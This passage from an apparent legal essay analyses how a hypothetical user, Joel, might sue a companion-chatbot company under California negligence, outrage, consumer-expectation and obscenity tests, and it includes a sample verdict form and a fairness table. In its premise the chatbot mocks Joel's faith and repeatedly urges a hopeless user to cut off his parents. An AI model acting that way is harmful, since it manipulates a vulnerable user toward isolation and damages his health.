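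Under *CACI No. 1603* (2025), a defendant is reckless if it gave "little or no thought" to the probable effects of its conduct, which is easier to prove than New Jersey's standard of a high probability of distress. But under *CACI No. 1600*, a plaintiff who relies on recklessness must also show that the defendant knew the plaintiff was present at the time, and this would be difficult for Joel. The chatbot was replying to him, but perhaps nobody at the company had ever heard of him. His lawyer could argue that the company knew whatever its servers recorded, but no court appears to have settled whether it did in this legal sense.

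The test for injury also includes a moral standard. Under *CACI No. 1604* (2025), emotional distress includes shame, but it is severe only if no reasonable person "in a civilized society" should have to bear it. Devout and secular jurors may disagree about how much shame a man should bear over scenes he requested. Joel would probably lose this claim, perhaps before trial, unless he found a message showing that an employee ignored a warning about users like him.

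### Whether the chatbot was less safe than users expect

For the defective design claim, Joel's judge would first have to decide whether ordinary consumers can form minimum safety expectations about a companion chatbot. If the judge decides they can, jurors would decide whether the chatbot was less safe than a reasonable consumer, rather than Joel himself, would expect. They would see the app, its advertisements and the transcript.

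The jurors probably wouldn't see either survey. Court decisions quoted in *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* treat expert testimony about what consumers expect as generally improper, because jurors are consumers themselves. The exception is for specialized products with a limited group of users. If the judge decided that companion chatbots were such products, the company could call an expert on what its own users expect, and those users are likely to be more tolerant than the county. So the national figure wouldn't formally reverse the county's, but the jurors would still bring the county's opinions with them.

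Joel had asked for the role play, and the mockery might disappoint a user without making the app unsafe. Jurors might agree that a chatbot sold as a friend shouldn't push a hopeless user to isolate himself. But even that claim would probably fail, because Joel has no physical injury. The judge's first decision, whether to let jurors use the test at all, is the weakest step, because another judge could look at the same app and refuse.

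### A sample verdict form and the appeal

Two of California's model verdict forms start with the defendant's fault. The first question on the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. VF-401. Negligence* (2025) is whether the defendant was negligent, and the first question on the council's *CACI No. VF-1600. Intentional Infliction of Emotional Distress* (2025) is whether the defendant's conduct was outrageous. In a dispute over values, it seems better to start with the injury, so that jurors who find no illness can stop before they reach any moral question. Joel's jury could receive a form in that order for his negligence claim.

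| Part | Question | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | 1. Did Joel Friesen suffer from depression during or after the conversations? | If no, stop. |
| Cause | 2. Which of these were substantial factors in causing it: (a) the role play, (b) the remarks about his faith, (c) the advice about his parents? | If none, stop. |
| Care | 3. Was the company negligent in how it tested and monitored long conversations with vulnerable users? | If no, go to question 6. |
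| Care | 4. Was that negligence a substantial factor in causing his depression? | If no, go to question 6. |
| Care | 5. What were his treatment costs, his lost wages and his damages for suffering from depression, and what percentage of the responsibility is his? | Go to question 6. |
| Moral judgment | 6. If you chose 2(a), were the scenes obscene by the standards of (i) the county, (ii) California, (iii) the nation? | Go to question 7. |
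| Moral judgment | 7. How much, if anything, would you award for his separation from his parents and his religion, apart from the sums in question 5? | Sign the form. |

Suppose the jurors choose only the advice in question 2 and answer yes to questions 3 and 4. In question 5 they enter $21,000 for treatment, $14,000 for wages and $90,000 for suffering, and find Joel 20 percent responsible. He gets 80 percent of the $125,000 total, or $100,000. In question 7 they award another $60,000. The judge strikes out the $60,000 because California abolished suits for alienation of affection in 1939 and a court can't assign a dollar value to a religion.

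The company appeals, arguing that the jurors punished an opinion. The appeals judges read the 23 pieces of advice for themselves. Joel's lawyer points out that question 3 concerned testing and monitoring, and argues that the company should have noticed its chatbot urging hopeless users to cut off *anyone*. The company reasonably replies that better testing would have helped Joel only by stopping the chatbot from giving the advice. The judges could justifiably rule for either side, but they would at least know that the $100,000 included nothing for the estrangement.

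Asking about all three communities in question 6 has a similar benefit. If the jurors had blamed the role play and the judge had chosen the wrong community's standards, the appeals court could use their answer for the right one.

### If Joel were 15

If Joel were 15, most of the moral disagreement would disappear. The surveys asked about adults, and new ones would probably find that large majorities everywhere object to selling explicit role play to a 15-year-old. Joel's consent would count for much less, and jurors would compare his own care with that of other teenagers. The jurors in K.G.M.'s case also had to decide whether Meta knew or should have known that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors, and they answered yes.

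Federal obscenity law fits this case less well than state laws on material harmful to minors. Under the Ninth Circuit's *20.32 Transfer of Obscene Material to a Minor*, prosecutors must prove that the sender knew the recipient was under 16, so a company that never checked Joel's age might be acquitted. The material must also be obscene by the standards of a community that excludes children. If the 38 percent figure is right, a jury using the national standard might acquit the company even though few Americans want a boy of 15 to read the scenes. Jurors in Boston might convict, because the comments to the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *4.18.1470 Transfer of Obscene Materials to Minors* reject a national standard.

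The mockery would still be protected opinion, but the advice would look worse to nearly everyone. Secular and devout jurors can agree that a company shouldn't tell a boy to stop speaking to the people who feed him.

### If the company's own policy had forbidden the output

Suppose again that Joel is 19, but that the company had a written rule against explicit scenes, insults to religion and advice to cut off relatives. The rule would help his negligence claim most. The company couldn't say that nobody foresaw the problem, and he could ask why it didn't enforce the rule. The rule would be evidence of what reasonable care requires, but it shouldn't settle the question. If it did, companies would be legally safer with no rules, and a company that banned only insults to religion would be setting the legal standard by its own values.

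The rule would also shape what consumers expect, but only if the company published it. In the outrage claim, the rule could help either side. It suggests the company had given some thought to the danger, which makes "little or no thought" harder to prove, but a message showing that employees knew the chatbot was breaking the rule would damage the company's case. The obscenity and harm tests would come out the same, because they don't depend on what the company promised.

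### If the chatbot had urged him to join a strict faith

Now suppose Joel's parents are secular. The role play is the same, but the chatbot mocks his lack of belief, urges him to join a strict faith and tells him 23 times to stop speaking to his parents. He becomes just as ill.

The obscenity test gives the same results as before, since it concerns only the role play. So does the harm test, because he has the same diagnosis and hospital bills. The negligence instructions don't change either, but jurors in a devout county may feel that he gained something. They could cut his award without appearing to favour anyone's religion by making him 60 percent responsible instead of 20. He would then get $50,000 instead of $100,000, and an appeals court would have trouble proving why. Jurors can therefore use the percentage in question 5 to make a moral judgment without it being obvious, even though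 the form tries to separate such judgments.

In the outrage claim, the notes to the model instruction list religious institutions among the relationships that have helped make conduct outrageous. That would help a secular Joel only if the chatbot spoke for a church, and the notes have no equivalent entry for groups that argue against religion. He would probably do worst under the consumer test, because jurors in his county may imagine an ordinary consumer who welcomes religious advice. In a mostly secular city, the devout Joel would have these disadvantages instead.

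Researchers could measure the difference by giving many mock juries the same medical evidence, with half hearing the devout Joel's case and half the secular Joel's. If the average awards differed by more than chance would explain, the test would be treating the two families unequally, whatever the jury instructions said.

### The five fairness questions

The table applies the five fairness questions to each test, based on how both versions of Joel's case would probably go.

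| Question | Obscenity | Harm | Negligence | Outrage | Consumer expectations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it give notice? | Partly. The law lists the sexual acts, but the company can't tell which community will count. | Mostly. Disapproval alone is never enough, though illness is hard to predict. | Partly. The company can test carefully, but jurors decide later what was enough. | Poorly. The word "outrageous" describes no particular conduct. | Partly. Advertising creates clear expectations about safety but few about religion. |
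| Does it treat moral groups equally? | Partly. Everyone counts toward the average, but the larger group controls it. | Mostly. Both versions of Joel need the same proof of illness. | Partly. Testing duties are neutral, but jurors can shift blame to a user they dislike. | Poorly. Jurors may excuse pressure that serves their own beliefs. | Poorly. Jurors may give the ordinary consumer the local majority's religion. |
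| Does it decide like cases alike? | No. The same scene can fail in the county and pass in the nation. | Mostly. Medical evidence travels well, but inference fills the gaps. | Partly. The design evidence is the same everywhere, but juries weigh it differently. | Poorly. Each jury has its own reaction, though early dismissals limit the damage. | Poorly. Judges may disagree on whether jurors can use the test at all. |
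| Does it rest on checkable evidence? | Partly. Both sides can attack a survey, but jurors may ignore it. | Mostly. Each side can examine the records and call a psychiatrist. | Partly. Test results are checkable, but the value of a lost faith isn't. | Poorly. Messages can prove knowledge, but nothing can prove outrageousness. | Poorly. Judges usually exclude experts on what consumers expect. |
| Does it protect minority views? | Partly. Serious value doesn't need majority support, but offensiveness depends on the average adult. | Yes. Even near-universal disapproval isn't harm. | Partly. The judge can keep opinions out of the questions but not out of jurors' minds. | Partly. Views that many people share are within the bounds of decency, but rarer ones may not be. | No. A user with unusual convictions isn't the ordinary consumer. |
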